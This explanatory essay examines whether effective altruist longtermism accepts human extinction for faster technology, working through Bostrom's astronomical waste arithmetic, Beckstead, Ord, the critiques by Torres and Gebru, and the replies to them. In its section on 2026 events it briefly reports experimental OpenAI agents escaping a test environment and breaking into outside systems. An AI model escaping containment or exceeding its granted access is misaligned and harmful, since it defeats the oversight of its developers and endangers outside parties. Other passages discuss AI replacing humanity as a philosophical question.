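# Did effective altruism's longtermism accept human extinction as a price for faster technology?

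## What is alleged, and the ideas needed to judge it

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement, named in 2011, that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. It first focused on global poverty and the treatment of farm animals. Many of its members later adopted longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time, and began to focus on technologies that might end humanity or spread it across the galaxy. Critics charge that this reasoning made advanced technology look so valuable that human extinction became acceptable if it meant getting the technology sooner. Defenders answer that longtermists consider preventing extinction far more important than speed. The dispute began in about 2021 and intensified sharply in the autumn of 2026, when EA's ties to the leading AI companies became a political issue.

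### The charge

The critics allege different things. One of the most persistent is the philosopher Émile Torres, who coined the acronym TESCREAL with the computer scientist Timnit Gebru in 2023. It covers seven ideologies, from transhumanism to longtermism, which they treat as one bundle. Torres claims ten years' experience inside the movement it describes. In *The Media Is Failing Us*, Torres (2026) presents extinction as a result of the plan succeeding, warning journalists that if AI companies built a superintelligence that shared this worldview, "the likely outcome will be the extinction of our species."

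Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, made a more conditional accusation in AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026). He imagined a forced choice between guaranteed human survival and a chance at an enormous sum of future happiness, and predicted that "some utilitarians may well think that human extinction is a risk worth taking." The blogger nescio13, who objects to longtermism but not to EA, complained in *On Existential Risk, and Michael Nielsen's Future* (2026) that a newspaper had interviewed William MacAskill, one of EA's founders, without asking how far the movement is responsible for "hurtling us toward a mass extinction of humanity event." That question is about the movement's effects, so the answer could be damning even if no effective altruist ever thought extinction acceptable.

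Such accusations conflate three claims. The speed claim is that faster technology is good whatever its consequences. The replacement claim is that human extinction is acceptable if AIs or posthumans (radically altered descendants of ours) carry on. The gamble claim is that some risk of extinction is worth taking for the sake of a technological future.

A person can hold any one of these alone. Take a chemist who thinks discovery good in itself, much as some people think a great painting has value even in a locked vault. She calls the splitting of the atom a good thing regardless of what anyone did with it afterwards. She can still refuse to stake humanity on the next discovery, because a thing can be good and cost too much, and the thought that machines might outlive us is no comfort to her. She holds the speed claim only. (There is an extreme form of it, on which speed outweighs every possible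 cost, and that form does bring the gamble claim along: anyone who would accept certain extinction would accept a chance of it.)

A philosopher could hold the replacement claim on its own. She might see no tragedy if humans freely stopped having children, over several thousand years, and left the Earth to happy machines, but also think it wrong to expose anyone to a risk of violent death. She would then forbid any project that might wipe people out, and she would be in no hurry for the machines to arrive.

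A man with a failing heart might accept a 1% chance that AI kills everyone in exchange for a 99% chance that it leads to a cure. He wants humans to enjoy the result, and would consider a world of contented machines without people a total loss. If ordinary drug research could save him, he would give up the AI. He accepts the gamble but neither of the other claims.

Torres mostly alleges the replacement claim. Jacobin (2025) summarised the accusation as "human extinctionist preferences" among Silicon Valley leaders who want digital beings to succeed biological humans. Hendrycks alleges the gamble claim, but his version relies on replacement because the prize he has in mind is the happiness of AIs. Neither argument depends on the pure speed claim.

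### The moral ideas

At its simplest, EA is advice about giving and careers. Talking Points Memo's *We Need to Talk about AI, the ‘Rationalists’ and ‘Longtermism’* finds the popular versions of longtermism absurd but still calls the basic EA idea "good advice and almost impossible to disagree with." A donor following this advice after seeing a moving appeal for a local museum would first ask how many children's lives the same money would save if it bought malaria nets, a question that doesn't involve the far future or AI.

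Longtermism adds a concern for people who will live far in the future. An engineer who worries that buried nuclear waste could leak in the year 5000 already shares that concern. Longtermists go further and point out that far more people could live in the future than are alive now, so the lasting effects of present choices may matter more than the immediate ones. *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, a hostile essay in the journal *Radical Philosophy*, identifies two premises that set the view apart. They are the empirical claim that we live at an unusual moment, in which humanity has gained the power to destroy itself, and the ethical claim that each additional person makes the world better, provided that person's life goes well enough.

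The ethical premise comes most naturally from total utilitarianism, the theory that the best outcome has the largest sum of wellbeing, whoever has it. Ten billion people with fifty units of wellbeing each have a total of 500 billion, while twenty billion people with thirty units each have 600 billion, so the second world is better even though everyone in it is worse off than anyone in the first. Because the theory counts wellbeing equally whoever has it, the happiness of AIs, if they can feel, counts exactly as ours does. Hendrycks builds his case on that point.

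A longtermist need not be a total utilitarian. Someone might care about the long run because she wants to spare later generations a permanent tyranny, without thinking there ought to be more of them. Even the *Radical Philosophy* essay grants that longtermists often insist on uncertainty about which moral theory is right, though it adds that they lean towards utilitarianism anyway. An argument that total utilitarianism has terrible implications therefore applies to many longtermists but not to longtermism as such.

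The main rival to total utilitarianism is the person-affecting view, on which an outcome is better or worse only for people who exist or will exist anyway. If a couple decide against having a child who would have been happy, they have made nothing worse on this view, because there is nobody for whom it is worse. A total utilitarian has to count the missing life as a loss, though other gains might outweigh it. The two views disagree most about extinction. On the person-affecting view, extinction is bad because of what living people lose by dying. A total utilitarian counts that loss too, but considers it tiny compared with the loss of all the good lives that would never begin.

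The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "existential risk" to mean a risk of ending Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently destroying its potential. Human extinction, the end of the biological human species, is different. An asteroid that sterilised the planet would cause both human extinction and an existential catastrophe. A permanent worldwide dictatorship would be an existential catastrophe even if humanity survived. If humans died out while flourishing AIs inherited the galaxy, that would be human extinction, but on Bostrom's wording it might not be an existential catastrophe.

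The last tool is expected value, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. An invented case shows how it works with the two moral views. Eight billion people each have forty years left to live. A new device has a 90% chance of raising that to eighty years and a 10% chance of killing everyone at once. If humanity survives, 100 trillion people will live after us, each for eighty years, with or without the device.

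On the person-affecting view, only people alive now count. Without the device, each can expect 40 more years. With it, each can expect 0.9 × 80 = 72 more years, so they should switch it on.

The total utilitarian counts the same gain, thirty-two years for each of eight billion people, or 256 billion years of life. But turning on the device also carries a 10% chance of losing 100 trillion later lives, which is an expected loss of ten trillion lives, or 800 trillion years. The total utilitarian therefore leaves the device off, because the expected loss is about three thousand times the gain.

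In a second version of the example, if the device kills everyone, 100 trillion AIs will live in our place, with lives as long and as good. If their happiness counts in full, the total view now recommends the gamble it forbade before, because the expected loss of later lives disappears and the gain to the living remains. Much of the disagreement between critics and defenders is about which of these two cases they think AI resembles. The example also leaves out time. If waiting would make the device safer, the question becomes how much delay a given amount of safety is worth.

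### How the dispute developed

Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in a 2002 paper. In another paper the following year, he argued that each year of delay in becoming a spacefaring civilisation wastes an immense number of possible lives, but that reducing existential risk matters far more than speed.

Both papers are older than EA, but the circles overlapped early. The philosopher Alice Crary (2026) gives the sequence. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and by 2006 he was collaborating with Toby Ord, later a founder of EA. In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose online community focused on better reasoning and on controlling intelligent machines, posted about "effective altruism." Ord and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can in 2009 and named their movement two years later. Crary infers that Ord "would have been aware" of Yudkowsky's ideas. That is plausible,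 but it doesn't show that those ideas are why he and MacAskill set up an organisation for charitable giving.

The word "longtermism" came later still, in 2017, when MacAskill first used it within the movement, according to Talking Points Memo. Ord published a book defending the position in 2020, and MacAskill published another in 2022 that became a best-seller.

Sustained criticism began in 2021. Torres's essay "Against longtermism," in the magazine Aeon, described a fringe theory that had become "richly funded and increasingly dangerous." In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, one of the movement's biggest funders, declared bankruptcy, and hostile attention spread well beyond philosophy. The *Radical Philosophy* essay, which dates from the aftermath, makes nearly the reverse of the complaint at issue here. It argues that longtermists are so preoccupied with extinction that preventing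 it would seem to justify "almost any means," and that they treat a climate disaster that kills billions as a lesser matter because some humans would survive it. It is hard to accept both this complaint and the complaint that longtermists are relaxed about extinction, unless the two use the word differently. They often do, with the *Radical Philosophy* complaint referring to the end of all intelligent life and the other to the end of our species.

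Events inside AI companies revived the dispute in 2026. In July, experimental OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into outside systems. A week after the disclosure, about 1,300 employees of American AI companies signed an open letter asking the government to slow automated AI development. The researcher Jacob Coxon then left Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and his public warnings caused widespread alarm. Reporters who looked into the people raising the alarm repeatedly found effective altruists among them.

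Hendrycks published his essay on September 9. A week later, according to Mathur (2026) in *P(doom)*, an account linked to the US Department of War posted that "the United States will NEVER be an effective altruist country." Some effective altruists took Hendrycks's criticism seriously. *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s*, a post on the movement's forum, recommended his article as well-informed and urged other members to prepare an answer.

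### Implication, belief and conduct

What a theory implies, what its holders believe and what they do are separate questions that need different evidence. Arguments settle the first. If total utilitarianism recommends replacing humans under certain conditions, it does so whether or not any utilitarian has noticed. Hendrycks's essay is mainly about what theories imply, and he allows that perhaps none of the people he names endorse extinction. Someone who sees what a theory implies can give it up, or keep it and add a rule against killing.

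Judging what people believe requires looking at what they say, and it is easy to mistake a prediction for an endorsement. Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive, spoke in October of a "silent consensus" in the AI industry that machines will displace humans as the driving force of society. In The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball explains that people share the intuition that this is inevitable, not a judgment that it is good.

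The best-known report of belief from that autumn has similar limits. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) wrote for Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, "safely hand over authority to superintelligent systems." Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will, as Castro reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). Axios stood by its story. Amodei's denial covers only his own views, so his staff may still think what Axios reported. The report concerns a handover, the deliberate transfer of lasting control to AI, which people could survive. The word "safely" suggests that the employees assume they would. The report is evidence that some people at one company are open to AI rule,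 but it is very weak evidence for any of the three claims about extinction.

The accusations about the movement's conduct, made within the same few weeks, contradict each other. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that the movement has grown too close to AI companies and "too open to handing ..." Wang (2026), in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, accuses it of organising a campaign to have the government slow AI down. Both may be right about different people, since EA is a loose movement without a single policy. Wang's evidence is largely forum accounts, past employers and shared funders, which establish who is connected to whom but are much weaker evidence of who planned what.

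We also can't tell people's motives from their conduct. An effective altruist who joined an AI company to make its models safer might have done the same work, and sped up the technology by the same amount, as a colleague who hoped the models would one day replace humans.

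## Bostrom's argument that safety matters far more than speed

The defenders' answer starts from *Astronomical Waste*, a short paper on what is lost through delay. In it, Bostrom (2003) asked what a utilitarian should make of a universe full of stars whose energy nobody is using. He answered in two steps that point in opposite directions, and a reader who stops after the first will reach a conclusion close to the critics' charge.

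### The waste and the apparent urgency

Bostrom begins by estimating how many people could be living on the unused energy. He takes the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes our own, and assumes that it has about 10¹³ stars (ten trillion). He borrows an estimate that a planet-sized computer drawing on one star could perform 10⁴² operations per second, and puts the processing power of a human brain at 10¹⁷ operations per second or less. Multiplying the stars by the operations and dividing by the needs of one brain gives room for 10³⁸ simulated minds at once. If each lives for about a century, every century of delay forgoes 10³⁸ lives, which Bostrom converts to about 10²⁹ lives per second. (The division comes out nearer 3 × 10²⁸, but nothing later depends on it.)

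Some readers will not want to count simulated people, so Bostrom gives a second estimate for biological humans only. With ten billion people around each star, there would be 10²³ people at once, and each second of delay would forgo more than ten trillion lives. He also quotes a much larger figure from the astronomer Milan Cirkovic, 10⁴⁶ lives per century, but doesn't rely on it because it assumes a civilisation could use all the lost energy, which is far beyond any known technology.

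If those lives would be worth living, a total utilitarian must regard their absence as an enormous loss, and settling space even one second sooner would create more happy people than any charity could save. Bostrom adds that someone who isn't a utilitarian but values friendship, noble character or beauty faces the same loss, as long as she thinks that more of these goods is better, however many there already are, and that it doesn't matter when they exist. He writes that there therefore appears to be a utilitarian argument for "the greatest possible urgency of technological development."

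Bostrom then writes that "the true lesson is a different one," because a catastrophe could destroy or permanently cripple a civilisation before it starts settling space. Galaxies last for billions of years, while nothing we do is likely to change the date of settlement by more than years or decades. Even a slight effect on whether settlement happens therefore outweighs any effect on when. He concludes that reducing existential risk should be a standard utilitarian's "priority number one, two, three and four."

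The abstract of *Astronomical Waste* already states the view Bostrom reaches in the third section, that utilitarians should maximise the safety of technological development and not its pace. The first two of the paper's four sections can produce the charge when read alone. They contain the memorable images and all the enormous numbers, and they assume that civilisation survives. On that assumption, a dangerous shortcut appears to have no downside, because its only effect is to make the good future start earlier. But Bostrom hedges throughout these sections, writing that accelerating technology "seems" to have the greatest effect on total value and that it "may seem" that a utilitarian should concentrate on it.

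Later longtermists correctly read Bostrom's essay as putting safety ahead of speed. Hilary Greaves and MacAskill, in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), cite Bostrom for the view that total utilitarians should maximise the chance "that humanity ultimately settles space," and don't mention speed. At least one opponent of slowing AI down reads the essay the same way. The forum post *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* describes it as an argument for preventing extinction over accelerating progress, but disputes that it applies to AI.

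### The exchange rate between risk and delay

Bostrom puts a number on the comparison without showing the working. One percentage point less existential risk, he says, would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. The derivation needs only three quantities. Let *p* be the chance that civilisation survives to settle the stars, *T* the number of years it could then use them if it started at once, and *d* the delay in years. If every usable year has the same value, the expected value of the future is proportional to

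*p* × (*T* − *d*).

Suppose a safety measure raises the chance of survival from *p* to *p* + *s* but costs *d* years. It breaks even when (*p* + *s*)(*T* − *d*) equals *pT*, and solving for the delay gives

*d* = *T* × *s* / (*p* + *s*).

With a billion usable years and a chance of survival that rises from 99% to 100%, the break-even delay is exactly 10 million years. Bostrom's "over" 10 million is justified because the stars should last for several billion years and because a percentage point is worth more to a civilisation whose chances are poor. A rise from 50% to 51%, for example, increases the chance of survival by a fiftieth rather than about a hundredth.

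| Usable years | Chance of survival rises | Delay worth accepting |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | from 99% to 100% | 10 years |
| 1 million | from 99% to 100% | 10,000 years |
| 1 billion | from 99% to 100% | 10 million years |
| 1 billion | from 50% to 51% | about 20 million years |
| 10 billion | from 99% to 100% | 100 million years |

Longtermists are accused of making the reverse trade. Suppose that reckless development would bring the good future ten years closer but add a 1% risk of extinction. If the future holds a billion usable years, the ten years gained are one hundred-millionth of the total. The added risk loses one hundredth of the total in expectation, about a million times more. To break even, reckless development would have to add no more than a one-in-a-hundred-million risk or save ten million years.

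The number of people the stars could support doesn't affect whether a ten-year delay or a 1% extinction risk is worse, because it multiplies both losses equally. On Bostrom's larger estimate, ten years of delay loses 10³⁷ lives. The billion-year future contains 10⁴⁵ lives, so a 1% risk of losing it is an expected loss of 10⁴³ lives, a million times more. With biological humans only, the two losses are 10²² and 10²⁸, which is the same ratio.

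The further ahead a person looks, the less extinction risk she will accept for faster technology, which is the opposite of what the charge against longtermism requires. Reaching a good future ten years sooner would be worth a 1% risk of extinction if that future would last only a thousand years, but the same trade would be absurd if it would last a billion.

The priority Bostrom gives to safety depends on giving distant years full weight. Economists often discount the future, counting a benefit for less the later it comes. If each year counted 1% less than the year before, starting the whole future a year late would reduce its value by about 1%, so a percentage point of survival would be worth only about one year of delay. Bostrom says that some discounting is compatible with his claim that the waste from delay is enormous, but it would make the priority he gives to safety much smaller. In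 his doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, Beckstead (2013) argues against this kind of discounting with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Someone buries broken glass in a forest, and a child steps on it either 10 or 110 years later. At a discount rate of 5% a year, the earlier injury would be more than a hundred times worse than the later one, though the wounds are the same. Longtermists reject discounting for reasons like this, so they can consistently give safety as much priority as Bostrom does.

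The AI researcher Paul Christiano reached a similar conclusion without counting stars. Christiano (2013), in *Astronomical waste*, a blog post that reuses Bostrom's title, starts from the fact that the universe is more than ten billion years old. It would be surprising if something that old were now losing its usable resources much faster than one part in ten billion a year. What we know of the main processes, stars burning out and the expansion of space carrying galaxies beyond reach, seems to fit. At that rate, a decade of delay would lose about a billionth of what we could ever achieve, while even a 0.1% risk of existential catastrophe means an expected loss of a thousandth. The estimate for delay is a rough bound based on what would be surprising, not a measurement, but even if the true loss were a thousand times larger, it would still be far smaller than the loss from that risk.

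The loss from delay may be even smaller. Sandberg, Armstrong and Cirkovic point out that the universe is cooling, and that a given amount of energy can do more computing in colder surroundings, perhaps 10³⁰ times more. A civilisation seeking the most computation would gather its materials early and then wait, using as little as it could in the meantime. On this account, many of the lives in Bostrom's calculation would be better postponed. Delay would still risk some loss, because the civilisation would have to secure the materials before they drifted out of reach.

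### Changing where the future ends up

Beckstead's thesis, which has become one of the main academic defences of longtermism, distinguishes two effects that people often confuse when they talk about progress. An action can speed up development, so that the world passes through the same stages sooner, or change its trajectory, the path it follows over the very long run. Beckstead notes that if Thomas Edison had not invented the light bulb, someone else would have done so later, so Edison's main contribution was to let people have it earlier. The US Constitution, by contrast, could easily have been a different document, and it became hard to change once it was in place. An existential catastrophe is the most extreme change of trajectory. *Past and future trajectory changes*, a later essay on the movement's forum, defines trajectory changes to exclude anything that "would have happened anyway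 a bit later."

He then compares the two kinds of action, using more pessimistic assumptions than Bostrom's. He gives humanity a 1% chance of lasting a billion years and, if it does, a 1% chance of lasting 100 trillion. These odds give an expected future of ten billion years. Cutting extinction risk by one in a million therefore adds 10,000 expected years, whereas any realistic speed-up of progress in this period is "probably measured in decades at best." The figures already assume that humanity is very unlikely to last so long, so a reader who shares that doubt can still accept the comparison.

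Beckstead thinks speed can still matter, because faster progress may itself alter the chance of survival. In his illustrative calculation, moving through the next century one year faster slightly reduces the time exposed to nuclear war. This lowers the risk of extinction by one in a hundred million, which is worth a hundred expected years, or a hundred times the year gained directly. He allows that another calculation could show an equally large increase in risk. In either case the effect on survival would dominate, so a longtermist deciding whether to accelerate a technology has to ask first how that would change the risk. An accelerationist could accept this method and argue that speed makes us safer, but could not use it to dismiss the risk.

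Beckstead (2013) explains his main disagreement with Bostrom in a shorter piece from the same year, *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*. He objects to the step from the premise that the future is astronomically valuable to the conclusion that reducing existential risk is the best way to improve it. Better social norms or political institutions might make everything that follows one millionth better, and that might be much easier to achieve than an equal cut in the risk of extinction. He proposes that longtermists should aim at good changes of trajectory in general, of which survival is one.

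Bostrom replied that weakening a principle can always make it more likely to be true, until it says only "do what is best" and reaches "perfect sterility." He wrote that his definition of existential catastrophe already included becoming stuck in a radically inferior state, and that perhaps most civilisations that turn out reasonably well will eventually approach the best possible path. If so, there is little to gain from small improvements now. This assumes a lot about history, and Beckstead seems right that calculations of waste can't establish it. Neither of them suggested that reaching a good future sooner could matter as much as reaching one at all.

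### When progress also brings the end nearer

The formula *p* × (*T* − *d*) favours speed because it treats the end of the future as fixed in advance, as it would be by the burning out of the stars, so each year saved at the beginning adds a year of flourishing. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Toby Ord examines what happens without that assumption. He draws the future as a curve whose height is the value of humanity's existence at each moment, so the area under it is the value of the whole future. Advancing all progress by a year shifts the curve one year to the left, and the effect on total value depends on whether the endpoint moves too.

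Whether faster progress benefits a civilisation can depend on what ends it. Suppose a civilisation has a quality of life worth 10 units a year for a century and 20 units a year for the next, and then it ends, for a total of 3,000. A burst of progress now moves everything forward by ten years, leaving only ninety years at the lower level. If an asteroid ends the civilisation on a fixed date, it gets 110 years at the higher level, and the total rises to 3,100. But if the cause is the invention of a weapon so destructive and easy to make that extinction soon follows, the burst of progress brings that forward too. The total then falls to 2,900, because the civilisation loses ten years at the lower level and still gets only a hundred at the higher.

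If the date of humanity's end is fixed, advancing progress by a short time gains that time multiplied by how much more a year is worth at the end than now. If the end comes earlier by the same amount, the advance adds no good later years and loses that time multiplied by the present value of a year. Humanity is therefore worse off unless life at present is worth nothing. In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord compares this second case to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better. The listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one song fewer.

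This matters to the charge because it removes the supposed benefit of reckless development. In the earlier calculation, ten years of speed gained at least one part in 10⁸. If the technology people are racing to build will also end civilisation, and the end comes at a certain stage of progress rather than on a fixed date, even that tiny gain disappears. Ord calls himself a natural optimist and an advocate for progress, and he doesn't conclude that progress is bad. He says that whether advancing it does good depends on how humanity will end, which nobody knows. He also allows that advances could be valuable again in a more complicated model, where a burst of progress skips over some of the danger.

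If the date of humanity's end is fixed, Ord reaches much the same trade-off between speed and safety as Bostrom. The value of avoiding extinction grows with the length of the future, but the value of an advance doesn't. If the future lasts a million years, roughly the lifespan of a typical species, moving all progress forward by one year is about as good as improving the chance of survival by one part in a million. Ord thinks the second is much more achievable, because advancing everything by a year might take something like the combined effort of all living people for a year. He finds an exception if the value of civilisation peaks very sharply, because an advance that lasted only until the peak could then bring a large gain. Otherwise, he thinks efforts to advance progress can match efforts to reduce risk only if they push some kinds of progress further than others. This approach, called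 differential technological development, speeds up protective technologies and slows dangerous ones.

### Faster technology, or technology at all

Bostrom's argument comes close to refuting the claim that longtermist reasoning makes speed worth a serious risk of extinction. A total utilitarian who applies the formula would accept some extinction risk for speed, but only a tiny one. With a billion usable years and good odds of survival, getting the future a year sooner justifies a risk of about one in a billion, which is an expected loss of eight lives among the eight billion people now living. Emphasising how many people the stars could hold cannot raise that figure to 1%, let alone justify certain extinction. The result also rules out reading Bostrom as supporting the extreme speed claim, that speed outweighs any harm.

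Bostrom's argument does not rebut the replacement claim, because *p* is the chance that some worthwhile civilisation uses the resources, whether or not its members are human. Beckstead likewise includes any valuable successors we might have under "humanity". The argument also does not apply to someone who cares only about people already alive, since, as Bostrom says, a long delay could mean that those people die before the benefits arrive.

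Beckstead's amendment provides another way to justify a gamble, because it counts the quality of the future as well as its existence. A total utilitarian can then trade one for the other. A 4% risk of extinction would be worth taking to make the future 5% better, since 0.96 × 1.05 is slightly more than 1. Ord's equations have the same implication, because a permanent proportional improvement is worth as much as an equal proportional increase in the chance of survival. Neither author recommends such a gamble. But someone who feared that a slower, more cautious world would settle permanently into bad values could use their framework to defend risking extinction, and pointing out that delay itself loses little value would not answer that argument.

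The largest gap is between delaying a technology and giving it up, because every comparison above assumes that those who wait will get the same benefits later. Bostrom defines safety as the probability that colonisation "will eventually occur," so by his standard humanity would have failed if it lived contentedly on Earth until the Sun made the planet uninhabitable. Suppose ten billion people could live on Earth in complete security for a billion years if they never tried to leave, but a failed attempt would kill them all. By Bostrom's figures for biological humans, the supercluster could support ten trillion times as many people for just as long. If there were no safer way to make the attempt, then or later, the total view would favour it at any chance of success above one in ten trillion.

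Hendrycks's forced choice is between guaranteed human survival and a chance at an enormous sum of happiness. Because it leaves no way to wait and gain the happiness later, the fact that delay loses little value gives a total utilitarian no reason to choose survival.

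## The critics' case and the replies to it

Bostrom's arithmetic gives longtermists almost no reason to hurry. This does not rebut most of the published criticism, because the critics object less to haste than to the future longtermists want and the people they might sacrifice to reach it.

### Humanity as a means

In *Against longtermism*, Torres called the view "quite possibly the most dangerous secular belief system in the world today." A second essay from 2021, *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* in Current Affairs, gives Torres's reasons at greater length. *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres, 2026) adds a prediction about what will happen once posthumans arrive.

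1. What matters most is that intelligent life from Earth fulfils its potential in the cosmos.
2. Fulfilling that potential means replacing humanity with a superior posthuman species, settling space, and creating an immense population of happy beings inside computer simulations.
3. Our species therefore matters mainly as a means. It has to last until it can produce its successors.
4. Once posthumans run the world, biological humans will be useless to them and will use up resources that they could put to better purposes.
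5. Posthumans will have no reason to keep us, so our species will die out if the plan succeeds.

The first three steps describe what longtermists supposedly value, and the last two are Torres's own forecast. Torres accepts that a person could want posthumans to exist without wanting them to replace us, but considers this "coexistence view" "totally implausible." Torres's accusation against someone who holds this view is that they would cause human extinction by mistake, which is different from accepting it.

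Torres is too confident that posthumans would not tolerate us. Powerful groups have often pushed aside weaker ones who had nothing to offer them, so the fear is reasonable. But people also pay for nature reserves and look after relatives who will never work again, and posthumans who started out as enhanced humans might have unenhanced parents. Whether they tolerated us would depend on what they cared about, and Torres's only evidence for that is that we would be no use to them.

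The 2026 essay also criticizes journalists for writing about AI successionists, who want newly built AIs to take our place, while overlooking people who want to become the successors themselves by merging with machines or copying their minds into computers. Torres calls both groups pro-extinctionist. If everyone on Earth moved into a computer, the biological species would end, which Torres counts as human extinction even if nobody died. By this definition, someone who hopes we will all live for a million years as software is an extinctionist, so readers who take extinction to mean that everybody dies will misunderstand the accusation.

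Torres's evidence about named people is too thin to support the argument. Amodei wrote that digital minds "might someday help humanity transcend its physical limitations" and that they carry risks. Torres adds, in brackets, that these are risks to overcome because transcendence is the ultimate goal. The quoted words don't describe transcendence as a goal, let alone the ultimate one. Torres also concedes that Amodei would probably never say publicly that our species should die out. Similarly, Torres describes Yudkowsky as asking whether we are "kind of too sad in some ways" to keep around, but this is a question rather than a claim, and "to keep around" is Torres's phrase.

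A separate argument concerns living people rather than the species. Greaves and MacAskill calculated that if 100 trillion people are still to come, cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point is worth a million lives (10¹⁴ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁶). In Current Affairs, Torres imagines them in front of two buttons, one that would save a million living people and one that would make that cut in risk, and says they would have to toss a coin.

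The Swedish scholar Olle Häggström, who is broadly sympathetic to longtermism, had already worried about where such calculations could lead. Torres repeats his example in *‘Before It’s Too Late, Buddy’*, a 2023 Truthdig essay. In it, the CIA tells the US president that a lunatic somewhere in Germany is building a doomsday weapon and has a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out humanity. Nobody knows who or where he is. If 100 trillion people would otherwise live after us, the expected loss is 100 million lives. Germany has about 83 million inhabitants, so a president who relied only on this arithmetic would destroy the whole country with nuclear weapons.

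This is a serious objection to maximising expected value without limits. But the president in the story kills people to prevent extinction, so the story cannot show that longtermists would accept extinction in exchange for something else. Torres's main real example has the same problem. In 2023 Yudkowsky called for a treaty under which countries would be ready, even at the risk of nuclear war, to bomb others that might be developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. When someone asked him how many people could die to prevent AGI, he answered that there should be enough survivors to rebuild the population, because there would then be "still a chance of reaching the stars someday." Torres takes 40,000 survivors as enough and concludes that Yudkowsky would let more than eight billion people die for the sake of reaching the stars.

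Torres quotes Yudkowsky's answer accurately, and it is revealing that Yudkowsky wanted survivors so that humanity might still reach the stars. But he believed that AGI would kill everyone, so on his assumptions the alternative to losing nearly everyone was losing everyone. Torres reports this belief earlier in the essay but leaves it out of the conclusion.

### What the quotations leave out

In *Response to recent criticisms of longtermism* (2021), Avital Balwit, then a researcher at Bostrom's institute, accused Torres of cutting quotations to make them look worse. Balwit is right about two of them. Torres repeats Bostrom's line about "priority number one, two, three, and four" without the words that limit it to standard utilitarians. Balwit points out that Bostrom isn't a utilitarian or any other kind of consequentialist (someone who judges actions only by their results). Torres also quotes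 Bostrom's description of a collapse from which civilisation could recover as "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind," but leaves out the next sentence, where Bostrom suggests that we should perhaps regard both such a collapse and an existential catastrophe as unimaginably bad. Without that sentence, Bostrom seems to dismiss billions of deaths.

Other quotations are fairer than Balwit's complaint suggests. Torres quotes Bostrom calling the worst disasters of history "mere ripples," but includes his acknowledgement that they were tragic for the people affected. Torres also quotes a long passage in which Beckstead finds it plausible that saving a life in a rich country matters more than saving one in a poor country, including the qualification "other things being equal." Torres's summary, that we should "care more" about people in rich countries, distorts this passage, because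 Beckstead was comparing the knock-on effects of saving different people, not their worth. Balwit adds that other things are not equal, because donations achieve more in poor countries, and that Beckstead was giving thousands of dollars to fight poverty there while living on about $20,000 a year as a student.

In *A Harmful Idea*, Torres replied that Balwit was defending her boss. That is a good reason to check her claims, but the missing words she pointed out are in Bostrom's papers.

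Balwit also disputes the second step of Torres's argument. She says that when longtermists talk about humanity's potential, they mainly mean the people who could live. If everyone alive learned that they were sterile, it would be sad for those who wanted children, and also because nobody would be left to hear music or laugh at a joke. Longtermists agree far more about what to avoid than about what to build. Balwit says that transhumanism, the view that we should use technology to exceed present human limits, is a fringe position among them. In the passages Torres cites as proof of transhumanism, Bostrom and Ord object only to ruling it out permanently.

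Her reading fits some longtermists better than others. She says that some would be content with a peaceful, prosperous humanity that stayed on Earth for the next billion years. Bostrom's classification of existential risks includes a permanent failure to reach technological maturity, his term for having nearly all the capabilities that physics allows, so by his standard such a future could be a catastrophe. Torres's second step describes Bostrom's early papers reasonably well but is a poor description of later longtermists as a whole. *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'*, a post on the movement's forum, makes a similar distinction. It grants that many of the criticisms of Bostrom "strike true" but argues that later versions of longtermism, above all Ord's, escape them. Torres also distinguishes earlier work from later work in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, written with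 Beard, which divides research on existential risk into three waves and calls only the first explicitly transhumanist.

The writer Ozy Brennan gives the fullest answer to the German example and others like it in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, an essay in the magazine Asterisk. Brennan argues that Torres is really objecting to moral philosophy, which is full of repugnant thought experiments. Philosophers debate whether to save one child or ten embryos from a fire without anyone supposing that they will start fires. Most treat arguments for accepting certain deaths in exchange for tiny changes in probability as paradoxes to be solved, and Brennan finds little evidence that effective altruists have acted on them.

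Brennan also concedes, in Torres's favor, that the danger lies in effective altruists' unusual willingness to act on some conclusions that other philosophers only discuss. They call refusing to go further "getting off the crazy train," but they have no principled way to decide when to do it. One gives a fifth of her salary for malaria nets and works on preventing engineered pandemics. Another worries about AI but won't accept that a larger, less happy population could be better than a smaller, happier one. Good sense about how easily a clever argument can go wrong stops such people from bombing Germany, and it is probably enough for most of them, though it isn't part of the theory.

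### Seven ideologies in one bundle

The TESCREAL thesis extends the accusation from a school of philosophy to an industry. The letters stand for these seven sets of ideas:

- transhumanism;
- extropianism, which favours settling space and creating many kinds of posthuman mind;
- singularitarianism, the expectation that people will build a superhuman intelligence fairly soon;
- cosmism, which Brennan considers almost the same as extropianism;
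- rationalism, the outlook of Yudkowsky's online community;
- effective altruism;
- longtermism.

Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind the attempt to build AGI descend from the British and American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. They say that the eugenicists' racism, ableism and other prejudices persist among people building AGI, and that the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power. They also say that the builders talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to avoid accountability. They propose abandoning systems that can supposedly do everything and working instead on defined tasks, for which engineers can write safety tests.

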